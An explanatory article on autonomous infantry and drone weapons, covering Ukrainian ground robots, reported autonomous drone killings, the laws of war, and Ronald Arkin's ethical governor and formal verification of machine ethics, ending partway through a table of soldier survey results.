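# Moral constraints and tactical judgement in autonomous infantry robots, and what happens when their sensors contradict their objectives

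## What an infantry robot is, what it may decide, and the law it must follow

An autonomous infantry robot is a ground machine that would do a foot soldier's work without a person directing each step. It would cross broken terrain, tell enemy fighters from everyone else, choose how to approach them, and fire. No ground robot known to be in service in late 2026 does all of that. Ukraine runs several thousand ground robots, some carrying machine guns or explosives, but in most cases a person drives them by remote control and decides when they fire. Engineers are now automating parts of this work, starting with navigation. Automation has gone further in aerial drones, which may already have killed people whom no human selected as targets.

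A soldier who is ordered to clear a building and finds children inside can stop, ask, or refuse. A robot has a goal, some rules and sensor readings, and its designers must decide in advance what it does when the readings conflict with the goal. The difficulty depends on how much the robot decides for itself.

### Three modes of autonomy

The best-known definitions come from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, explains the directive's three categories. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon also selects and attacks targets by itself, but a human watches and can halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific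 groups of targets that an operator has chosen.

Two infantry weapons illustrate the difference between semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) describes a self-aiming rifle, which is semi-autonomous because it cannot fire until the soldier selects a target, though its computer picks the instant to fire. The entry also describes a sentry gun that fires at any moving object inside a set area. The gun is autonomous if its crew switches it on and walks away, but operator-supervised if a soldier sits at a screen with a working off switch. That supervision may be limited, because a person monitors and reacts far more slowly than the gun does and may switch it off only after it has made a mistake.

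Many writers instead describe humans as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but they apply these labels differently, so it is safer to ask who selected the target. Just Security uses "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, while *Warfare* reserves it for an ordinary pistol and puts the self-aiming rifle "on the loop".

Even that question does not always have a clear answer. The directive's examples of a specific target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may search for them individually. Infantry scatter faster than tanks and are harder to tell apart. A robot ordered to attack the squad in a certain trench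 may well find the trench empty and several men in the village behind it. If it looks for "the squad" there, it is choosing its own targets, regardless of its official classification.

The category also depends as much on policy as on engineering. Anduril, a US arms company, sells a drone called the Altius that can find and track targets by itself. The company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. An army could remove that restriction without rebuilding the drone.

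### Ground robots in late 2026

Most ground robots in Ukraine are low tracked or wheeled platforms that carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. They were not presented as autonomous in January 2026, when they took part in more than 7,000 operations, most of them deliveries, according to Ukrainian figures in eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026). Their use in combat is newer and less common.

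Noone (2026), in *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*, describes one such fight. Five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied small buildings north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region. Ukrainian operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with large-calibre machine guns. People controlled all five machines and made the decision to attack. In July, a Ukrainian machine-gun robot called the ARK-1 landed on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-occupied coast, in a raid whose outcome is unclear.

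News broke in April 2026 that robots had captured a Russian position. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) calls this a milestone but warns against reading too much into it. Ground robots of this kind are still mostly operated remotely, and their autonomy tends to be limited to narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's display. People therefore probably drove the robots and chose what to shoot at. RAND expects the machines to support infantry rather than replace them for the foreseeable future.

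The clearest case of a ground robot making decisions under combat conditions involves no weapon. In late August 2026, Ukraine's Achilles brigade sent TerMIT ground vehicles with a navigation module called AI KIT on a 17-hour route. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) relays the account of the manufacturer, Tencore, which calls it the first military operation with AI-controlled ground platforms. The software searched for a track, assessed whether the vehicle could get through, and followed a preset procedure where it could not. People set the mission, and Tencore is still working on vehicles that keep moving without operator input, communications or GPS, so "AI-controlled" here means well short of full autonomy.

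Reports sometimes don't specify who or what was in control. Another Militarnyi story, *Ground Drone from 3rd Assault Brigade Destroyed Bunker with Russian Infantry Inside* (2026), describes a robot loaded with explosives that reached the "presumed entrance" of a shelter and blew it in. Soldiers chose the bunker, but the story doesn't specify whether one of them also steered the robot to the door and set off the charge. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Pulls Off First-of-Its-Kind Drone Assault Across Dnipro* describes marines using an aerial drone to set an explosive robot down across the river, and it also leaves out who or what controlled the robot.

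In February 2026 Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoid robots to Ukraine for trials. Each stands about 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighs up to 180 pounds. eWeek reports that they went to do reconnaissance, while the machine-written summary in OECD's *Autonomous Humanoid Combat Robots Tested in Ukraine by US Startup* says they did logistics. Neither account mentions the robots choosing a target. Foundation wants a later model to handle any weapon a human can, but for now the company and the Pentagon both say that a person must authorise any lethal decision. The Ukrainian army is unenthusiastic about humanoids, which it says are heavy, expensive and prone to falling over.

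Unreliable control links are pushing all these machines towards autonomy. Jamming, bad weather or a hill can cut a radio signal. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range, and a blast can sever it. The Dobropillya operation depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that Russia is working with China on ways to block it. Tollast expects Ukraine to put much effort into fully autonomous ground robots and probably to succeed at scale. In *Ground Robots Are Arriving on the Front Lines*, Hartman, Philips and Panter (2026) likewise see ground robots starting to catch up with aerial drones after a long lag.

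### Killings without a human choice of target

Aerial drones show the effects of that pressure. Both sides in Ukraine have long used machine vision for the last stretch of an attack, when the drone locks onto a target an operator has already picked. Three reports describe more autonomy than this.

The oldest case concerns Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The panel's report is weak evidence of a killing. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) noted that the report does not make clear whether these drones killed anyone, and the manufacturer disputes that the weapon was fully autonomous.

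The second is a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024. New Scientist broke the story on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told the magazine that ten quadcopters flew to the front in a "Terminator mode", with no connection to anyone, to search for targets and strike them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) includes the quotation "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the dead included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

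That account is plausible and the technology exists, but the only source is a man who sells it. He says no video came back, so nobody saw what the drones selected. That stretch of the front was under constant attack, so a person found dead there afterwards could have been killed by something else. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, since Ukraine officially prohibits AI from making the final targeting decision.

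The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the city and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. According to the summary in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to that gas station, and it selected a target by itself on the final stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

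Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the grounds for believing that no human was steering:

- The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and none of the half-dozen or so in the group was sending radio signals.
- Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside, a civilian minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The module's memory was unencrypted. It held terrain images for keeping the drone on course, and code that, according to the Ukrainian experts, showed which kinds of object it should recognise and attack.

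The deaths are beyond doubt, and the physical evidence for autonomy is strong. But that evidence comes from investigators and officials on one side of the war, and the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The reporters photographed the modules from two other drones.

It is also unclear how to classify the case. A person picked a gas station, software picked a tank, and the blast killed three civilians who were not near the intended point and whom no one had selected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The propane tanks of one named gas station are arguably a "specific target group", which would make the weapon semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's wording. The three people died however the weapon is classified, which is a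 reason to look beyond its category to the law on attacks.

### The law that applies

The laws of war are the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict. They impose duties on people, so a commander who sends a robot can break the law, but the robot, like a rifle, cannot. The practical question is whether the commander can use the robot to attack lawfully. Many of the relevant rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

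The first rule, distinction, allows an attacker to aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. Suppose two men in ordinary clothes run across a street during a firefight, one bringing ammunition to a machine-gun crew and the other bringing water to his family. Only the man bringing ammunition loses his protection from attack, and only while he is doing so. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

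Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It bans an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If a rifleman is firing from the third floor of an apartment block while families shelter in the basement, shooting back at his window is probably lawful. Driving an explosive robot into the stairwell and bringing the building down on everyone to stop him is almost certainly unlawful. The judgement would be harder if the third floor held the headquarters of a whole assault, and the treaty provides no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

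The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not what they thought. For infantry, this can be as simple as shouting into a cellar and listening before anyone throws a grenade. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that this duty is much harder to meet when a weapon's link to its operators is jammed. Once the link is lost, the only human input is what people gave the software before launch, which showed it what a kind of target looks like but never the actual object it will hit. The opposing view, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz also cites, is that existing law already covers this case because whoever launches the weapon stays responsible for the consequences, including the checks made beforehand. This view addresses who is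 responsible but does not make the checks any better.

Nobody may attack a person who is hors de combat, or "out of the fight". The Protocol covers anyone who has been captured, who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or who is too wounded or sick to fight, provided that the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. After the explosion at the bunker, a reconnaissance drone filmed a surviving soldier trying and failing to crawl out through the rubble. He would be protected if he were too badly hurt to defend himself or if he clearly signalled surrender, which he might need a free hand to do, but not merely because he was stuck. A second robot arriving there would have to judge which of these situations he was in when all it could see was an arm and some dust.

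Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when its members may use force. They cannot permit what the law forbids, and they usually permit less than the law does. For example, the law allows a soldier to shoot a sleeping enemy combatant, but a patrol watching a ceasefire line may have orders to fire only if someone fires first, and those orders may change overnight. A robot would therefore need rules that its commanders can rewrite during a campaign, as well as legal rules that they cannot change.

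### Why a street is harder than the sky

Machines have selected and attacked targets for decades in settings where these rules are easier to apply. Israel's Harpy drone has homed in on enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. Sensors can recognise all these targets by their physical properties. An air-defence radar emits a recognisable signal, and few civilian objects fly like a rocket. Iron Dome can rely largely on an object's direction and speed to identify a threat.

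On a street, the lawful target and the protected person are both people of the same size and temperature, moving at the same pace. They differ in what they are doing and why, and that can change in the second it takes to drop a rifle. Walls, smoke and parked cars hide most of the scene. Civilians also live there, so a mistake is far more likely to harm one than it would be in the air or on the open sea.

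Moving is also harder. Wheels and tracks keep robots cheap and easy to repair, but infantry can climb, jump and wade through places that wheeled and tracked robots cannot cross. RAND compares the problem with that of driverless taxis, which have difficulty in city traffic even with road markings and traffic laws to rely on. The AI KIT mission suggests that movement is becoming easier, but identifying targets is not becoming easier with it. AI KIT can treat a fallen tree and a wrecked car alike, as obstacles of a certain size and nature, without telling them apart. An armed robot has to distinguish a gunner behind the car from a man hiding from one.

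### From sensor to trigger

A robot that fires on its own judgement has to get from raw data to a shot, or to no shot. The work divides into six stages:

1. **Sensors.** Cameras, thermal imagers, laser rangefinders and microphones turn the scene into data, with noise and gaps.
2. **Target identification.** Software turns the data into labels, each with a confidence, meaning an estimated probability that the label is right: "person with rifle, 0.87".
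3. **Tactical planning.** The labels, a map and the objective go in. A proposed action comes out, such as moving to a corner, waiting or firing.
4. **Constraint check.** A separate program compares the proposal with coded versions of the law and the rules of engagement, and passes or blocks it. The ethical governor, designed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, is the classic example.
5. **Firing.** The weapon aims and shoots, and the people in front of it react, which makes the earlier data out of date.
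6. **Stopping.** A command, a fault or a lost link should bring the machine to a halt or to some other safe condition, and the US directive has requirements on this too.

Errors at one stage carry into the later ones. The constraint check receives only the labels from the second stage, so if a label is wrong, the program can apply the right rule to the wrong facts and approve the shot. The objective enters at the third stage, where a planner that scores well by attacking will keep proposing attacks as long as the labels permit them.

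The Zaporizhzhia drone had a crude version of the same chain. It had a camera, a stored picture of the terrain, software trained to recognize propane tanks, and a route that led into a building. No account of the wreckage mentions anything that checked for people nearby. Because the drone carried no antenna, nobody could have called it off in the last seconds, even someone watching the gas station who could see who was there.

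## Turning the laws of war into machine rules: the ethical governor

Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology designed the ethical governor, the program that checks a proposed attack before the weapon can fire. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, called it an artificial "conscience", though it works more like a checklist. In 2009 he, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a working prototype. The US Army Research Office supported the project with a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM.

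The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. Arkin's version reviews each action proposed by the planning software, then allows, modifies or suppresses it. Its designers deliberately required every lethal action to go through this second check.

In the design's notation, ρ is the response the robot proposes to a situation, and P<sub>l-unethical</sub> is the set of all lethal responses that break a rule. The robot may not carry out any response in that set, so if ρ is in it, the governor replaces ρ with ø, the null response, and the robot holds fire.

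### What a rule looks like inside the machine

Each law or order becomes a record called a constraint. The table lists its seven fields, with the prototype's entries for a rule about cultural landmarks.

| Field | Purpose | Entry for the landmark rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
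| Brief description | A label for people to read | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | The law or order in words | Bars attacks on cultural property, such as religious buildings |
| Classification | Sorts rules into groups and sets their order | Not given in the example |
| Logical form | The condition the software tests | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

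A rule's type, active flag and logical form determine whether it blocks a shot. Its descriptions only let the software tell an operator which rule blocked the shot, so if a programmer translates a law badly into the logical form, the robot follows the bad translation.

The prototype keeps the laws of war in long-term memory and the mission's rules of engagement in short-term memory. Commanders can rewrite the rules of engagement between missions, but changing the legal rules requires "two-key permission". The active flag slightly weakens this separation because the designers also meant it to record operator overrides.

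*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program that advises operators about their responsibility before a mission. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of slides on Arkin's design, lists operator override as that program's function, so a human can overrule the governor. In a survey for the same project, 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the figure is weak evidence of what soldiers or civilians in a war zone would want.

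### The order of the checks

The governor applies its rules to evidence from the robot's perception software, which assigns each detected object to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a confidence λ. Commanders set a threshold τ for each class before the mission. Briggs states the basic rule that the response is ø whenever λ is below τ. If τ for combatants is 0.90 and the software classifies a man with a rifle as a combatant with a λ of 0.87, the robot may not shoot him. It may instead try to become more certain, for example by moving to get a better view.

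A second program combines the sensor data with maps, mission orders and outside intelligence, and turns them into plain assertions such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is close to a medical facility". It posts these to a shared store called the evidence blackboard, and works them out afresh each time a proposed action arrives. The governor then goes through these steps:

1. It confirms that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that military necessity exists, and that someone has assumed responsibility.
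2. It checks that the target's λ has reached τ. If not, the robot does not fire.
3. It tests every active prohibition. If even one is true, it blocks the shot. Where the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner. In other cases it reports the problem and replans.
4. It tests every active obligation. If none is true, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
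5. It searches for a weapon and an aiming point that keep civilian harm within an accepted level. If it finds none, it blocks the shot.
6. The robot fires and reports.

The original pseudocode went straight from the search in step 5 to firing without checking whether the search had succeeded, although the accompanying text treated a failed search as a veto. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a 2012 account of the same system by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, added this check to the algorithm.

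The whole procedure fits into one logical expression, once the robot has authority to use force:

**Fire = D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ P**

D means that the target's λ is at least τ. The Fs are prohibitions, the Os are obligations, and P means that the search found an acceptable weapon and aiming point. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". One true F makes the expression false, however many Os are true. If every F is false, at least one O must still be true.

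In this respect the governor is stricter than the law. The law allows a shot at a sleeping enemy combatant, but the governor would block it unless the mission's orders required it. This protection depends heavily on how officers write the orders. "Engage all enemy soldiers in the zone" obliges the robot to engage every enemy soldier it finds there, asleep or awake, so step 4 no longer restrains it inside the zone.

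### Weighing civilian harm

Step 5 is the design's version of proportionality. Arkin based it on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce civilian deaths as well as not intend them.

The prototype estimates the harm from a few statistics about each weapon. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, the sample data give a 500-pound GBU-12 bomb a 90% chance of success and a Hellfire missile 20%. The bomb can harm noncombatants within 2,000 feet and the missile within 20. The program counts the people and buildings inside these circles, then looks up how much harm the target justifies:

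| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the program permits |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The designers made up these values and the weapon statistics to show how the program works, not to propose policy. But the table gives no number of deaths for "low" or "medium", so someone would have to decide whether three civilian deaths count as "low". At level 5 it permits any amount of harm, which leaves the prohibitions as the only legal check. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, doubts that any known governor could judge proportionality.

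Another weakness of the search is that it minimises harm for one weapon without checking whether another would do less. It begins with the most effective weapon, tries every aiming point for it, and keeps the one that does least harm. If that harm is acceptable, the search ends; otherwise, it moves to a less destructive weapon. Stopping at the first acceptable weapon falls short of Walzer's principle and of the legal duty to choose means that keep civilian harm low.

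### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator, and published two scenarios in detail. Both involve a fixed-wing drone, not a ground robot. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 laser-guided bombs, and may attack only inside two marked kill zones. Its targets have a military necessity value of 2. The designers set the drone's planner to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

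In the first scenario, which the 2012 account describes as loosely modelled on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. They are inside a kill zone, and the drone has identified them with enough certainty. The planner proposes an attack. The blackboard records that the target is discriminated and that it is close to a cultural landmark, because the designers counted a cemetery as one. These facts meet both conditions of the landmark rule, so the prohibition applies. The governor suppresses the attack without checking the obligations or estimating civilian harm, and passes the reason to the planning software, which can inform a human commander.

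In the second, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies at first, and an obligation does, because the mission's orders include "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The governor then begins its search with the GBU-12. It rejects aiming points where the blast would damage the hospital, which the law protects, and others where it would damage the apartment building, because that much harm is unacceptable for a target of this value. Eventually it finds a point that spares both buildings, and permits the strike.

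The designers acknowledge that the taxi is still within reach of the blast and that the strike may kill the people in it. No aiming point for the bomb removed all risk to civilians, and the table allows low collateral damage at level 2. But the drone was also carrying Hellfires, whose danger radius in the sample data is a hundredth of the bomb's. A missile might have spared the taxi, but with a much lower chance of destroying the convoy. The search as published would not have considered a missile, because the bomb had already passed.

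In these two scenarios, a coding choice also protects a cemetery more firmly than a hospital. The target's position at the cemetery was enough to block the attack, while at the hospital only damage to the building counted as a violation. The sample statistics put the bomb's structural damage radius at 500 feet, a quarter of the distance at which it can harm noncombatants. A hospital 600 feet from the explosion would therefore pass the test for buildings, and the calculation would include its patients only as possible casualties.

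The demonstrations show that the logic runs and that a veto reaches the weapon, but not how often the governor would be right, because in both cases the drone already had information about the enemy, the landmarks and the taxi. An infantry robot would have to gather such information itself from a street corner.

### What the governor cannot see

The design assumes accurate target discrimination. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan called this a major assumption in 2009, and in 2012 Arkin and colleagues conceded that such discrimination was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to become better at it than humans eventually, because robots could carry more kinds of sensor, process data faster and share information over a network. Until then, if the software labels a farmer "combatant, 0.95" because he is carrying a long-handled tool, he will pass the threshold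 and the later checks will treat him as a combatant.

How the governor handles missing evidence is a less obvious problem. It permits a shot only if every prohibition comes out false. The prototype tests the prohibitions with propositional logic, in which a statement is either true or false, and the published algorithm has no branch for "unknown". The designers do not explain what happens when nobody has posted an assertion about hospitals. Presumably the rule about hospitals comes out false, as it would if the robot had searched and found none.

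Suppose medics turned a school into an aid post this morning, and smoke hides the red cross on its wall. A robot sees a gunman outside. He passes the threshold, and the robot's orders require it to engage him. The outside intelligence that the governor uses might well include a permanent hospital, but it doesn't include this aid post, so no prohibition evaluates as true. The harm estimator counts nobody behind the wall because the blackboard has no record of anyone there. The expected harm is therefore "none", which the table permits at every level of necessity. The robot fires without any part of the governor malfunctioning. This is an inference from the published algorithm, not a test result, and a different interpreter could behave differently.

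Under this design, the robot holds fire if it is unsure that the man is a combatant, but it may shoot if it knows nothing about the building behind him. A programmer could correct this by requiring a positive assertion, such as "area searched, no protected site found", before any shot. The robot could often obtain one in open desert, but almost never on a street full of closed doors, where it would hardly ever fire. Some people would consider that the right outcome, but an army buying the robot might not.

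Setting a separate threshold for each class of object would help when the evidence is partial. Commanders could require 0.90 certainty before the robot treats someone as a combatant but only 0.20 before it treats a building as a hospital. These thresholds would not protect a hospital that the sensors missed completely.

### Proving that a machine follows its rules

Two simulated scenarios cover very little of what a robot might encounter. Formal verification aims to cover more by proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. One method, model checking, explores every situation that a simplified model of the program can reach.

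In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied it to an uncrewed civilian aircraft. In one case, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. It can turn left and hit the runway lights, turn right and risk hitting a member of staff, or continue towards a crewed aircraft crossing ahead. An outside planner lists these routes and notes which ethical concerns each might violate. The software compares the worst violations first, then the lesser ones, and turns the aircraft left.

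Every route available to the aircraft may damage something, so it has no equivalent of holding fire. Dennis and colleagues therefore rank the wrongs and let the software commit the least serious one, whereas Arkin's governor has an absolute veto. A veto suits an armed robot better, because the robot can nearly always decline to shoot. But holding fire can also lead to deaths, for example when the robot spares a gunman who is shooting at civilians, and the governor counts only the harm the robot's own weapons would do.

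For the proof they used a different case, in which another aircraft flies straight at the drone and evasive manoeuvres may or may not work. The checker explored 54 states of the model and took 21 to 25 seconds for each property. It showed that whenever the software chose a plan that violated a concern, every plan it had not yet tried violated one at least as serious. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) state more generally, in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, that the software chooses the most ethical available plan, but only "to the best of its beliefs".

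The proof takes those beliefs, the ranking and the planner's notes as given. The earlier paper also states that its software concludes all is well if it holds no belief that the brakes have failed, so an undetected fault counts as no fault. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption. The same assumption would lead a robot to treat an attack as permitted because it had not detected a hospital.

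The ranking can also be wrong, and the same paper contains an example. In its text, hitting the crewed aircraft is the most serious violation, with a rank of 4, and damaging the drone is the least serious, with a rank of 1, but the printed code for the brake failure reverses these numbers. Under the paper's method of comparing plans, that code would send the drone straight on towards the crewed aircraft. Since Dennis and colleagues report that the drone turned left, this is probably a mistake in the printed listing. But a proof that the software obeys its ranking would succeed with either set of numbers. Nallur similarly warns that a single typing error could reverse the priorities of a small humanoid robot that two researchers programmed with Isaac Asimov's three laws.

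Checking particular cases can catch mistakes of this kind, even when each score and rule looks sensible on its own. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) describes a smart home that would not evacuate its residents during a fire. Its designers had scored safety at +10 and having to leave the house at −1, and had added a rule against intending any negative consequence. Residents reach safety by leaving the house, so the software apparently treated leaving as an intended negative consequence and ruled it out.

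Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed a stricter standard three years before Arkin's prototype. Their robot may act only if it can prove that the action is permissible under an ethical code that humans have chosen. They write the code in deontic logic, which adds operators for obligation and permission to ordinary logic. (Arkin's group managed without these operators, on the grounds that the laws of war already state fairly clearly what they require and forbid.)

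Their example is an imaginary intensive care unit with two robots. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could withhold an expensive painkiller to save money. Humans must choose among four candidate ethical codes for the robots, and a theorem prover shows that only one guarantees the best outcome, in which neither robot does wrong. The proof assumes that the robots fulfil their obligations and that the description of the hospital is correct. If the prover cannot settle a question, the robot stops and waits for people to resolve it.

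Requiring proof that a shot is permitted makes holding fire the default, so missing evidence about the aid post could keep the robot from firing. But this protection depends on how the code is worded. A rule that permits any shot "unless a hospital is on record nearby" would again let the robot fire when the aid post is missing from its records.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that one limit of their method is a paradox the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation. It ought to be that, if he operates, he tells the patient he will. If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient he will. Jones does not operate. In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that he ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The logic does not allow both, so an ordinary lapse produces a contradiction.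 Classical logic allows any conclusion to be derived from a contradiction, including that firing is permitted.

A battlefield robot would often be in this position, because many duties in war begin only after someone has done wrong. Soldiers should not shoot a civilian, but if they do, they ought to treat the wound. Other deontic logics can handle such duties, and in 2006 Bringsjord's group was still working to adapt them. The group was less worried about speed, because it estimated that a realistic system would need no more than about four million formulas, which computers of the time could already search quickly enough. It advised most firmly that nobody should build robots for life-or-death situations unless people can first state the governing principles in plain language.

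### Later work, to 2026

Arkin's group next tried to make the robot respond to its own mistakes. The 2012 account describes an "ethical adaptor" that keeps a running score called guilt. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it can detect with its earlier estimate. The score rises if the damage was worse than expected or if people criticise the robot's conduct, and only an operator override can lower it during a mission. As the score rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons one class at a time, starting with the most destructive. Once the score passes a maximum, the robot cannot fire at all until humans have reviewed what happened, though it can still scout.

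The increase after an attack is

**Guilt = a(β − θ)**

where β combines casualties and damage, θ is a threshold for the individual robot, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that can be lower on more important missions. If β − θ is 40, an ordinary mission with a = 0.75 adds 30 points, but an urgent one with a = 0.25 adds only 10. The same deaths would then restrain the robot less when its commanders want the target more.

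The adaptor also depends on someone noticing the harm. In a simulated test, an uncrewed helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties. Ground forces then found two dead noncombatants. Without the ground forces, the score might have reflected only the damaged building, which the robot could detect itself.

Much of the later research moved away from weapons. Arkin told Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care. RPI's *Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* describes a wider programme on moral competence in robots, which the US Navy funded. Paul Bello, one of Bringsjord's co-authors, oversaw it as a programme officer. No army is publicly known to have put a governor like Arkin's on an armed ground robot.

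*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a governor with a "consequence engine", which predicts the results of each possible action before safety and ethical rules select one. In one test, a robot had to stop a person from falling into a hole. A model checker showed that the person would stay safe if the robot could find a safe path to them whenever it believed they were in danger. The team also calculated the probability of a fall, which is more useful than a yes-or-no answer when the robot might arrive late.

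Work on writing and enforcing such rules continues. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) uses Petri nets, a mathematical way of modelling processes, to check decisions about risk. In *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues apply social, legal and ethical rules to a system while it operates. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verification throughout an AI system's development, with adjustable priorities for rules that conflict. It also cites work by Ghosh and Smith that tests deontic logic on a drone in changing surroundings.

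These methods check rules and decisions more thoroughly than Arkin's prototype did, but a complete robot also has parts that do not use explicit symbols, such as the neural networks that recognise objects. Partly for that reason, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) called full formal verification of complex systems unrealistic and said that verification would supply only some of the evidence that a machine is safe. In 2023 Dennis still listed "getting the information necessary to start ethical reasoning" as an open question in the field.

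## What written rules leave out, and whether that defeats them

An armed robot could fall well short of an ideal soldier and still behave better than the soldiers who actually fight. Arkin bases the argument for such robots in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* on that comparison, expecting them only to break the laws of war less often than people do.

The main advantage of robots would be that they have no lives to protect. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway is holding a rifle or a broom may be killed while waiting for a better look. A robot can wait, and if the figure fires, the army loses a machine. Robots would feel no fear, anger or wish for revenge. Arkin thinks they could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of forcing new information to fit existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian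 airliner in 1988.

Arkin and colleagues point out that a robot could therefore never plead self-defence after killing a civilian, but they do allow it to fire in defence of human soldiers. An infantry robot would often have them beside it, so this exception could remove much of the advantage.

### What the survey of soldiers shows

Arkin's evidence about people comes mainly from a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). In late summer 2006, 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines answered it anonymously. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property without need. Another finding was that 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Arkin also lists these results:

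| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

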